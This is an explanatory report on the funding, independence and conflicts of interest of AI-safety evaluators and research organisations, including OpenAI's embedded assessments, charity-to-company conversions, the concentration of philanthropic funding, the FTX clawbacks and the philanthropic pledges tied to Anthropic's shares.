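Evaluators also rely on what a company's staff tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported the company's claim that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

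Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a reasonable confidentiality rule against people who are also raising safety concerns. The messages to METR and the findings of OpenAI's investigation would help settle the matter. The three said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators may now learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

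Five weeks later OpenAI announced its first agreements for outside assessors to work inside the company, choosing METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

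The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), show how detailed such an agreement can be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

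These terms are better than a simple veto because readers will at least know where the gaps are, but they still let the company decide whether much of the staff's evidence reaches the public. Under the agreement, Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo may be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

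Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug their training, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

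### Who will choose and pay the auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what standards to meet.

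The commitment is voluntary and the companies will hire the auditors, so presumably they will also choose and pay them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition if its staff follow its conflict-of-interest rules, but its use of free tokens makes the second harder to judge. Anthropic has given METR employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

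Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to AI companies. One alternative Curi mentions is Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI for clients. A contractor with many other customers would lose less if an AI company dropped it, but it may hope to sell that company other services.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence on how to pay auditors. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed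 several rules together, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the fee's source. A smoke reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI is deceptive. AI companies could still pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, though the six companies' commitment does not require this.

### From charity to company

Some research charities become companies themselves. Ought, a charity that wanted to use AI to improve reasoning, developed Elicit, which later bought Ought's intellectual property and took on most of its staff. Less than two years after that, in early 2025, Elicit raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* compares this with the accusation that OpenAI's conversion was a theft from the public, and raises the question of how Ought's donors feel about it.

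American law allows such a sale, but the charity must receive fair market value, especially if the buyers include its founders or directors, because its assets may not enrich insiders. Its board can protect itself by leaving the decision to members with no stake in the sale, obtaining an independent valuation and recording its reasons. If insiders pay too little, they must return the difference and pay a federal tax of 25% of it, rising to 200% if they don't return it in time. State attorneys general can also intervene, and California requires notice before a charity sells substantially all its assets. After the sale, the charity must spend the proceeds on its charitable purposes.

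Donors get no shares or refund. They keep the tax deduction for their gift, and any unspent restricted grant must still go to its stated purpose. If they think the sale price was too low, they can complain to the attorney general but usually have no right to sue. They can sometimes check the sale, because a US charity that disposes of more than a quarter of its net assets must report it on its annual tax return.

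Elicit's later valuation does not prove that Ought sold too cheaply, because by then Elicit had spent more than a year developing its product during a boom in AI investment. But even a fair price for the intellectual property may leave out much of what the donors paid for. They also paid to assemble a team, and a charity doesn't own its staff, who can leave for a new company at any time.

Taking shares instead of cash would let a charity benefit from the buyer's later growth. Suppose a charity sells its software for $2 million in cash, and investors later value the buyer at $100 million. If the charity had taken a tenth of the buyer's shares instead, they would now be worth up to $10 million, but they would have been worth nothing if the company had failed. A board that expects to spend the money soon may reasonably prefer cash.

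Apollo has explained its change more fully. It started with eight researchers and engineers under a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and began building tools to monitor AI agents that write code. An outside firm valued the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that value. However, Apollo hired the valuer itself, and its announcement does not give the price. Apollo says it had told foundations from the start that it might convert.

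Another argument for becoming a company is speed. Luthien, a smaller AI-safety nonprofit, says grant cycles are slower than the market it wants to influence. It was still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status, and it wanted to join a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies. Converting could also free donors to fund work that has no buyers, if customers will pay for safety tools.

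The main argument against conversion is that it gives an evaluator new people to please. Apollo is offering its monitoring tools first to companies that lead in developing or using AI agents, which may include companies it evaluates. Its published conflict rules cover fees, grants and investments but do not mention customers for its products. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second if the board grows to six. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. These directors may put the mission first, but the rest of the board can outvote them.

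OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the largest case. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that capped its investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares (Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026)), but it dropped that part of the plan after talks with state attorneys general. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept its oversight and received a stake worth roughly $130 billion (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025)). That stake now supports the OpenAI Foundation's grants. Altman argued that the new form, without the profit cap, would make it easier to raise capital (Fortune (2025)). The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for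 the public", but acknowledges that the nonprofit's safety committee can apparently still halt the release of a model. OpenAI never made clear how large the cap was, so outsiders cannot calculate whether $130 billion was a fair price for the profits the nonprofit gave up.

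## Who pays for AI-risk organisations, and how concentrated is the money?

Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the money that known funders gave to AI-safety work in 2025. It was already the main donor to CSET, GovAI and, in the institute's last years, FHI, and it has since begun to give far more. The OpenAI Foundation gave the field nothing in 2025, but its $130 billion stake in OpenAI could make it the richest funder of AI-safety work.

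### How Coefficient Giving spends a billion dollars

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

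These are commitments, so a three-year grant such as Epoch AI's probably counts in full in the year it is approved. The field's annual budgets will therefore grow more slowly than the totals suggest. Even so, giving seems to have grown faster than the funder planned. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that would not need large sums until later.

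At Coefficient Giving, one member of staff, the primary investigator, examines a proposal and recommends a sum. Typically only one other person must now actively approve it. The funder tried a quicker procedure in 2025, in a call for technical research proposals, and its technical giving rose from $46 million to $157 million across more than 200 grants. It has since shortened investigations and removed other steps, especially for grants clearly above its usual standard. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields medallist, is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. He got approval for an initial $10 million grant 12 days after his first conversation with the funder.

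Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, so it regards delay as harmful. It still follows the "hits-based" approach behind its first grant to CSET. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that perhaps 1% of the bets in a hits-based portfolio produce all the value. A funder who believes this will worry more about missing a great project than about paying for a poor one.

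A second full review is worthwhile if it saves a larger share of the budget than it uses of the time in which the work is useful. Suppose it would stop one bad grant in every twenty grants made, saving $50 million, or 5%, of a $1 billion budget, and that the work will be useful for only three more years. If the review delays every project by a month, it uses about 3% of that time and is worth having. If it takes three months, it uses about 8%, and the funder should skip it. Coefficient Giving has not published estimates of how many bad grants its old procedure caught, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

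Besides wasted money, there is a risk of conflicts of interest, because funders and applicants in this field often know each other. An extra reviewer may notice a conflict that the first two people share. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, and its August commitments came to about $5 million per person. It describes staff time as its main constraint. With little extra work, a separate team could review a random sample of grants after approval, which would show whether quality had fallen without delaying any grants.

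Coefficient Giving is also doing more to set the field's direction. Its staff encourage recipients to submit bigger plans, look for founders for organisations the staff think should exist, and urge employees of AI companies to start projects. In March, Berger warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A funder that helps found an organisation, suggests its budget and pays most of it will find that trap hard to avoid.

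### The other funders

The estimates below are in millions of dollars and are based mostly on what funders had published on their websites, in announcements and in job advertisements by the summer of 2026. They cover only AI safety work, as far as it can be separated from other work.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
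| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn's money | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 2 |
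| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for urgent gaps, with several donors | 10? | 10? | 1 |
| Manifund | Platform on which all grants are public | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training charity that began making grants in 2026 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects | 3? | 3? | 1 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Longview's website listed a total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, and the estimate for 2026 just doubles the increase over that half-year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. The foundation has two people working on the subject, so it will have to choose between making large grants, hiring quickly and leaving the decisions to others.

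Small funders matter more to newcomers than their totals suggest. Coefficient Giving's public grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, compared with roughly $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 at Manifund. A student with an idea needs a grant closer to Manifund's size. MATS, the training programme whose alumni now make up a large part of the field, was a students' side project when Open Philanthropy gave it its first $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows.

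### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each round, it recruits several outside evaluators instead of hiring staff to pick grants, and combines their judgements with a method called the S-process.

Each evaluator reads the applications and states how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Software then simulates every evaluator spending a share of the budget in small steps. At each step, an evaluator's next dollars go where that evaluator thinks they would do the most good, given what everyone has already allocated. The evaluators see the result, discuss their disagreements and revise their figures. Tallinn decides how much of his money should follow each evaluator's judgement, and he makes the final decision on the grants.

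Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to split between a laboratory and a newsletter. The evaluator values the first dollar to the laboratory at 10 and the first dollar to the newsletter at 6. The value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000 for the laboratory and $300,000 for the newsletter. The best split is $250,000 for the laboratory and $50,000 for the newsletter, because the next dollar is then worth 5 in either place. If another evaluator has already allocated $100,000 to the laboratory, the first evaluator's best split becomes $200,000 for the laboratory and $100,000 for the newsletter.

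Under this method, an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator rather than a majority. This gives unusual projects a better chance than they would have with a voting committee, but it also helps projects that one evaluator has misjudged. An evaluator who expects the others to fund a popular laboratory can also understate its value and save the money for a personal favourite. Discussion only partly prevents this.

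The process is also slow. Applications for the fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and recommendations were due between September and November. In 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. It uses the same method but plans four rounds a year, with about two months between deadline and decision. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's $10 million in less than a quarter of that time.

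### Measuring the concentration

In the S-process, several people share the judgement about grants, but most of the money still belongs to one man. Anyone measuring concentration has to choose between counting who directs the grants and counting who provides the money. The available figures mostly show who directs the grants.

Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares: H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². For funding, H is 1 if one funder gives everything and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

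The amounts for 2025 total $554 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 400/554, or 72%, and its square is 0.52. All the other funders together add 0.02, so H is 0.54, equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders. For 2026 the total is $1,793 million and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 56%. Its square is 0.31, Longview adds 0.04 and the OpenAI Foundation adds 0.02, so H is 0.37, equivalent to about 2.7 equal funders. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when H exceeds 0.18, but they use that threshold to review mergers, and it isn't applied to charity.

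The question marks in the table mark two funds whose estimates have no clear year. Leaving them out of both years changes H to 0.57 and 0.38. Some money is also counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund. This is a minor problem because all the funds involved except Coefficient Giving are so small that their squared shares hardly affect the total.

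The choice of which funding to count makes more difference. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of public grants in two of its programmes, one of which also covers other global catastrophes. Its own figure of $351 million gives an H of 0.51. Both calculations omit the Future of Life Institute, government grants and direct gifts from rich people, such as Moskovitz's $10 million to MIRI.

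The result could change far more if the index counted the people who own the money instead of those who direct it. Longview mainly advises donors, and the sources of most of the money it directs are not public. If ten donors contributed equally to its $350 million, H for 2026 would fall to 0.34. If Moskovitz and Tuna supplied all of it, as well as all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, H would be 0.59. Neither extreme is likely. Coefficient Giving's money is also less concentrated than the index assumes, because more than $200 million of the $1 billion or so that it directed to all causes in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same share of its AI-safety money, about a fifth, came from many small donors, H for 2025 would be about 0.35.

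Funding therefore becomes less concentrated between 2025 and 2026 only if the forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation hold. Even then, an applicant may not notice the change. A group that wants to lobby for strict laws can't ask a science foundation for the money, and the Center for AI Policy in effect had only one large funder it could ask, regardless of how many funders the field had.

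### When the FTX money disappeared

AI-risk organisations briefly had a second very large funder. In February 2022 the foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, opened the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the autumn it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and similar causes. On 10 November its whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

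Some grantees had hired staff or signed leases expecting money that never arrived. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help, but paused most new commitments of this kind while it decided how much to raise its standard for funding. This also made grants harder to get for groups that FTX had never funded.

FTX's estate asked charities to return money they had already received, so that it could repay customers. American bankruptcy law generally lets a failed company's estate recover gifts made in the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent at the time, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, which was GovAI's fiscal sponsor when FTX collapsed, agreed to return about $26.8 million. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and the estate went to court in 2023 to get records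 of the money. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

A demand for repayment is worse for a charity than a broken promise of funding, because the charity may already have spent the grant on salaries. Prudent boards had to hold back cash in case the FTX estate demanded repayment, and some of that money stayed idle for a year or more. The estate, meanwhile, recovered about $1.3 billion by selling Anthropic shares that Bankman-Fried had bought for $500 million.

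### The fortunes of AI companies

Anthropic's shares may pay for much of the field's next expansion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. That is over a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. However, the pledged money can go to any charitable cause, and one founder is about to give to a government savings scheme for children.

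Anthropic also plans its own fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% is worth $75 billion. Anthropic says none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. Founders and staff may still spend their own money on politics.

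The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, which would have no owner. Anthropic says this gives it more flexibility, for example to pay money directly to groups of people as well as to nonprofits. It says the fund may address the effects of AI on jobs, but has not said how much, if anything, would go to outside research on AI safety.

The fund and earlier pledges by founders and employees would together make up roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026)). The founders pledged about 7.5% of the company and the fund would hold 5%, so the employees' pledges come to about 7.5%, worth over $100 billion at the offer price. Employees have given generously partly because Anthropic adds to their gifts. A scheme for early employees matched gifts at three to one, so a $1 million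 gift of shares sent $4 million to charity, and the company says about half its staff take part in donation-matching (Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Shareholders bear the cost of the matching, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes as a surprising item in the figures that prospective investors saw before the offering.

Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, they may put shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later, with no deadline. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated with Berger for Asterisk, calls these funds a scandal because the charities that hold them earn fees on money that has not been granted. Berger thinks the funds typically pay out around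 20% a year, well above the 5% that private foundations must spend. Reich replies that this average hides accounts that pay out nothing for a lifetime. Asterisk discloses that it receives money from Coefficient Giving, though Reich still criticised freely in the debate.

The pace of spending matters as much as the size of the pledges. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Donors would spend $37 billion a year if they gave away 10% of that annually, or $18.5 billion at the 5% minimum for private foundations. Reich points out that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. That is a share of their total wealth, while Ransohoff's 10% is a share of money already set aside for charity, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Berger considers her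 estimate reasonable but says the outcome could vary very widely because it depends on the value of two volatile companies.

New donors could make the field's funding less concentrated, or they could all give through the same adviser. Reich thinks many of them want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests giving through an organisation such as Coefficient Giving, which already has the staff. Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, expects well under half of the new money to follow its advice. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he says the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

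### Does scrutiny now depend on share prices?

In September, Stan argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, a term for a financial contract whose value follows the price of something else. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents. Much of the money Coefficient Giving and its peers hope to receive next will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fall, the people who check the companies will have less to spend.

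A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's entire expected AI-safety budget for 2026.

One worry is that budgets will rise and fall with the market. A crash in AI shares would probably hurt several funders at once, because Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its 26% stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent, Meta, is also an AI company. The concentration index treats these funders as independent, so it understates the danger. AI companies short of cash might also cut their own safety teams at the same time.

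The other worry is about incentives. An evaluator whose findings led a government to block a profitable model could reduce the wealth that funds its next grant. This could have an effect even if no evaluator received an order or thought about share prices, because donors could prefer organisations whose view of AI resembles their employer's. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes this case about Anthropic's staff, who share information, friends, financial advisers and an interest in the company's success. It also raises the objection that thousands of employees will disagree with one another, and that some may fund groups close to PauseAI, much as employees of drug companies give to critics of their industry. It answers that the staff's giving only needs to lean one way on average to change the field.

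Berger's reply to Smith is mainly about what would happen without philanthropy. He says the expertise at places such as Redwood would clearly not exist, that governments move slowly and have had trouble keeping staff at their AI safety institutes, and that companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good reason to accept the money, but the organisations still depend on their donors. Growing government budgets for AI safety, which the essay counts as an opposing force, would reduce that dependence more directly, since tax revenue depends much less on two companies.

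Some donors see an advantage in the link between AI companies' share prices and safety funding. AI companies are likely to be worth most when their systems are advancing fastest, and if that is also when the danger is greatest, safety money will arrive when the field needs it. The reasoning fails if something else, such as high interest rates, pushes shares down while the technology keeps improving. Critics find the arrangement as strange as a climate charity living off oil shares. A donor who wanted to give the field the steadiest support would sell most of the shares and spread the money over other investments, but many Anthropic employees seem unwilling to sell. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that buyers struggled to find sellers before the company went public, and that many staff apparently thought it was worth more than its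 valuation.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025, and a spokesperson said this was to avoid profiting personally. Selling the stake would have reduced the conflict of interest further, because a nonprofit that keeps it has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

There is a little evidence on whether a funder's shares in a company affect how the organisations it funds rate that company. SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which criticises this relationship, also records that SaferAI used a published method to lower Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The lower score is evidence against simple favouritism, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic deserves first place, since a biased rater could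 lower every company's score without changing the order.

A fall in share prices would do less damage than FTX's failure did. In the Transformer article, a commentator named Kaufman points out that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. The risk is therefore to future grants, and a charity can protect itself by saving. MIRI's reserves from 2021 carried it through the cryptocurrency crash that followed. Recipients of AI money could do the same if they sold donated shares immediately and kept two or three years' spending in reserve. Coefficient Giving, however, encourages its grantees to increase their budgets now.

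## Do funders, hosts and clients influence what these organisations conclude?

SaferAI's ratings are hard to interpret because nobody knows how it would have ranked Anthropic if Tallinn had not been its main donor. Most claims that money shapes research on AI risk are hard to test for the same reason. Donors and reports can be looked up, but they don't show what the same researchers would have written for a different funder.

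### Four routes

Funders, hosts and clients can affect an organisation's conclusions by four routes, and different evidence would reveal each of them.

| Route | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | Money goes to people who already hold a certain view, and others leave the field | Application records in which a funder rejected equally good proposals from people who disagreed with it |
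| Choosing the question | A grant or contract pays for one subject and not another | Research agendas that change when the funder changes |
| Self-censorship | Researchers avoid a subject or soften a sentence to protect future income | Confidential interviews; drafts that are blunter than the published versions |
| Altering a finding | A funder, client or manager removes or rewrites a result | Contracts with a veto, correspondence, or results that independent researchers can't reproduce |

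Agreement between a funder and its grantees doesn't prove that the funder changed their conclusions, because it may have chosen people who already agreed with it. Suppose 100 equally able researchers apply for grants, and half of them think AI could cause a catastrophe. A funder who shares their worry supports 40 of them and 5 of the others. Almost nine in ten grantees now agree with the funder, though none of them has changed their mind. The funder's choice still affects public debate, because a legislator who consults only the grantees will meet eight worried experts for every one who isn't worried, even though the applicants were evenly divided.

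Timing can sometimes help to show whether a funder influenced a recipient's views or simply shared them. Open Philanthropy gave Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million for AI-safety research in 2017. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, says he became seriously alarmed only in 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. The six-year gap makes it less likely that the grant shaped his view.

### Evidence from AI-risk organisations

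The large funders openly choose which people and subjects to fund, and Coefficient Giving also helps to start new organisations. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) argue that the ambition to reshape whole fields of expertise is central to effective altruism. Their research included 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential-risk studies and transhumanism, and 15 more on AI safety. They argue that effective altruists disagree about how to reshape these fields. Some favour decentralised giving in the hope of radical breakthroughs, while others favour a more technocratic approach of steady progress.

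The Future of Humanity Institute provides the clearest evidence that funding can affect what an organisation studies. Its early subjects followed its funders' interests, and it chose more freely once Open Philanthropy supported it. None of this shows that a funder changed an organisation's conclusions.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field's members come to share ideas. Their qualitative study covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their opening illustration, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and, in the evenings, reads safety papers posted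 on the same forums. Recruitment and research reinforce each other, and members carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

This is good evidence of how a newcomer could absorb an outlook without receiving a grant, but weaker evidence of funders' influence, because the researchers did not compare people who had received money with similar people who had not. They also chose not to study parallel communities in depth. Climate scientists and development economists may have equally close networks of forums, mentors and prizes, so the study can't show whether AI safety is unusual.

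The best-known testimony about self-censorship comes from Carla Cremer, the former FHI scholar, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, who published a paper in 2021 criticising the methods and assumptions of existential-risk studies. They wrote that some senior scholars had urged them not to publish it, for fear that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not name these scholars, some of whom may have thought the paper was bad. Fear of a funder also does not prove that the funder would retaliate, but it can be enough to cause self-censorship, even among scholars with secure reputations, as these were.

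In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest with prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. Winning entries included an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1%, and an argument that AI systems were unlikely to become deceptive by default. However, a prize is a smaller commitment than the years of salaries a sceptic would need to run an institute.

Direct evidence of altered findings is scarce. In the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI concealed its client's name for a time, but nobody showed that it had changed a score. METR's risk report comes closer to such evidence, because both the companies and METR cut material from it. Careful editing can also involve cuts, so only the earlier drafts would show whether METR was being cautious or trying to avoid offending the companies. Influence on consultancies is even harder to check, because a client who dislikes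 a private forecast can choose not to publish it.

It would also be hard to tell if a result had been changed. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone, but if such checks were common, at least one of the papers would probably have cited one.

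Universities can influence conclusions in less obvious ways. Oxford's control over FHI's appointments could filter out unusual people, much as a funder can. But nobody seems to have accused the faculty of changing a research finding, even in the recriminations over FHI's closure.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work apart?

If donors had built a closed field, its members should seldom work with outsiders. The nearest outsiders are AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination and surveillance. Two recent studies measured how separate the two groups are.

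Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

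The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. About half of the authors in the network had worked on both safety and ethics. TheFIGURE is also higher than the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), so it may leave out many of the authors who worked on both. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. Shuffling the labels only lowered this to 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

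Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, and used a language model to score how seriously each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really connecting them, 59 tried to join them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Rejection was more common among ethics papers (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%).

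When the researchers scored a sample by hand, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is less independent than it looks. "Disengaged" is a harsh label for a paper on biased loan decisions that doesn't discuss scheming AI systems. Without figures for another pair of neighbouring fields, it is hard to say whether 95.4% is high.

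Neither study recorded who paid for the research. The separation could come from donors, but also from different training or conferences, or from lack of interest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the effect of funding sources among the questions they leave open.

### What better evidence looks like

Medicine has the strongest evidence on sponsorship, because researchers can compare many studies of similar products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

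The usual signs of poor research did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at "blinding", which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), sponsors can affect the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, the choice of results to report and the "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's in an otherwise sound trial.

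Part of the gap may not reflect bias, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. Still, they had a large set of comparable studies sorted by who paid, which nobody has for AI risk.

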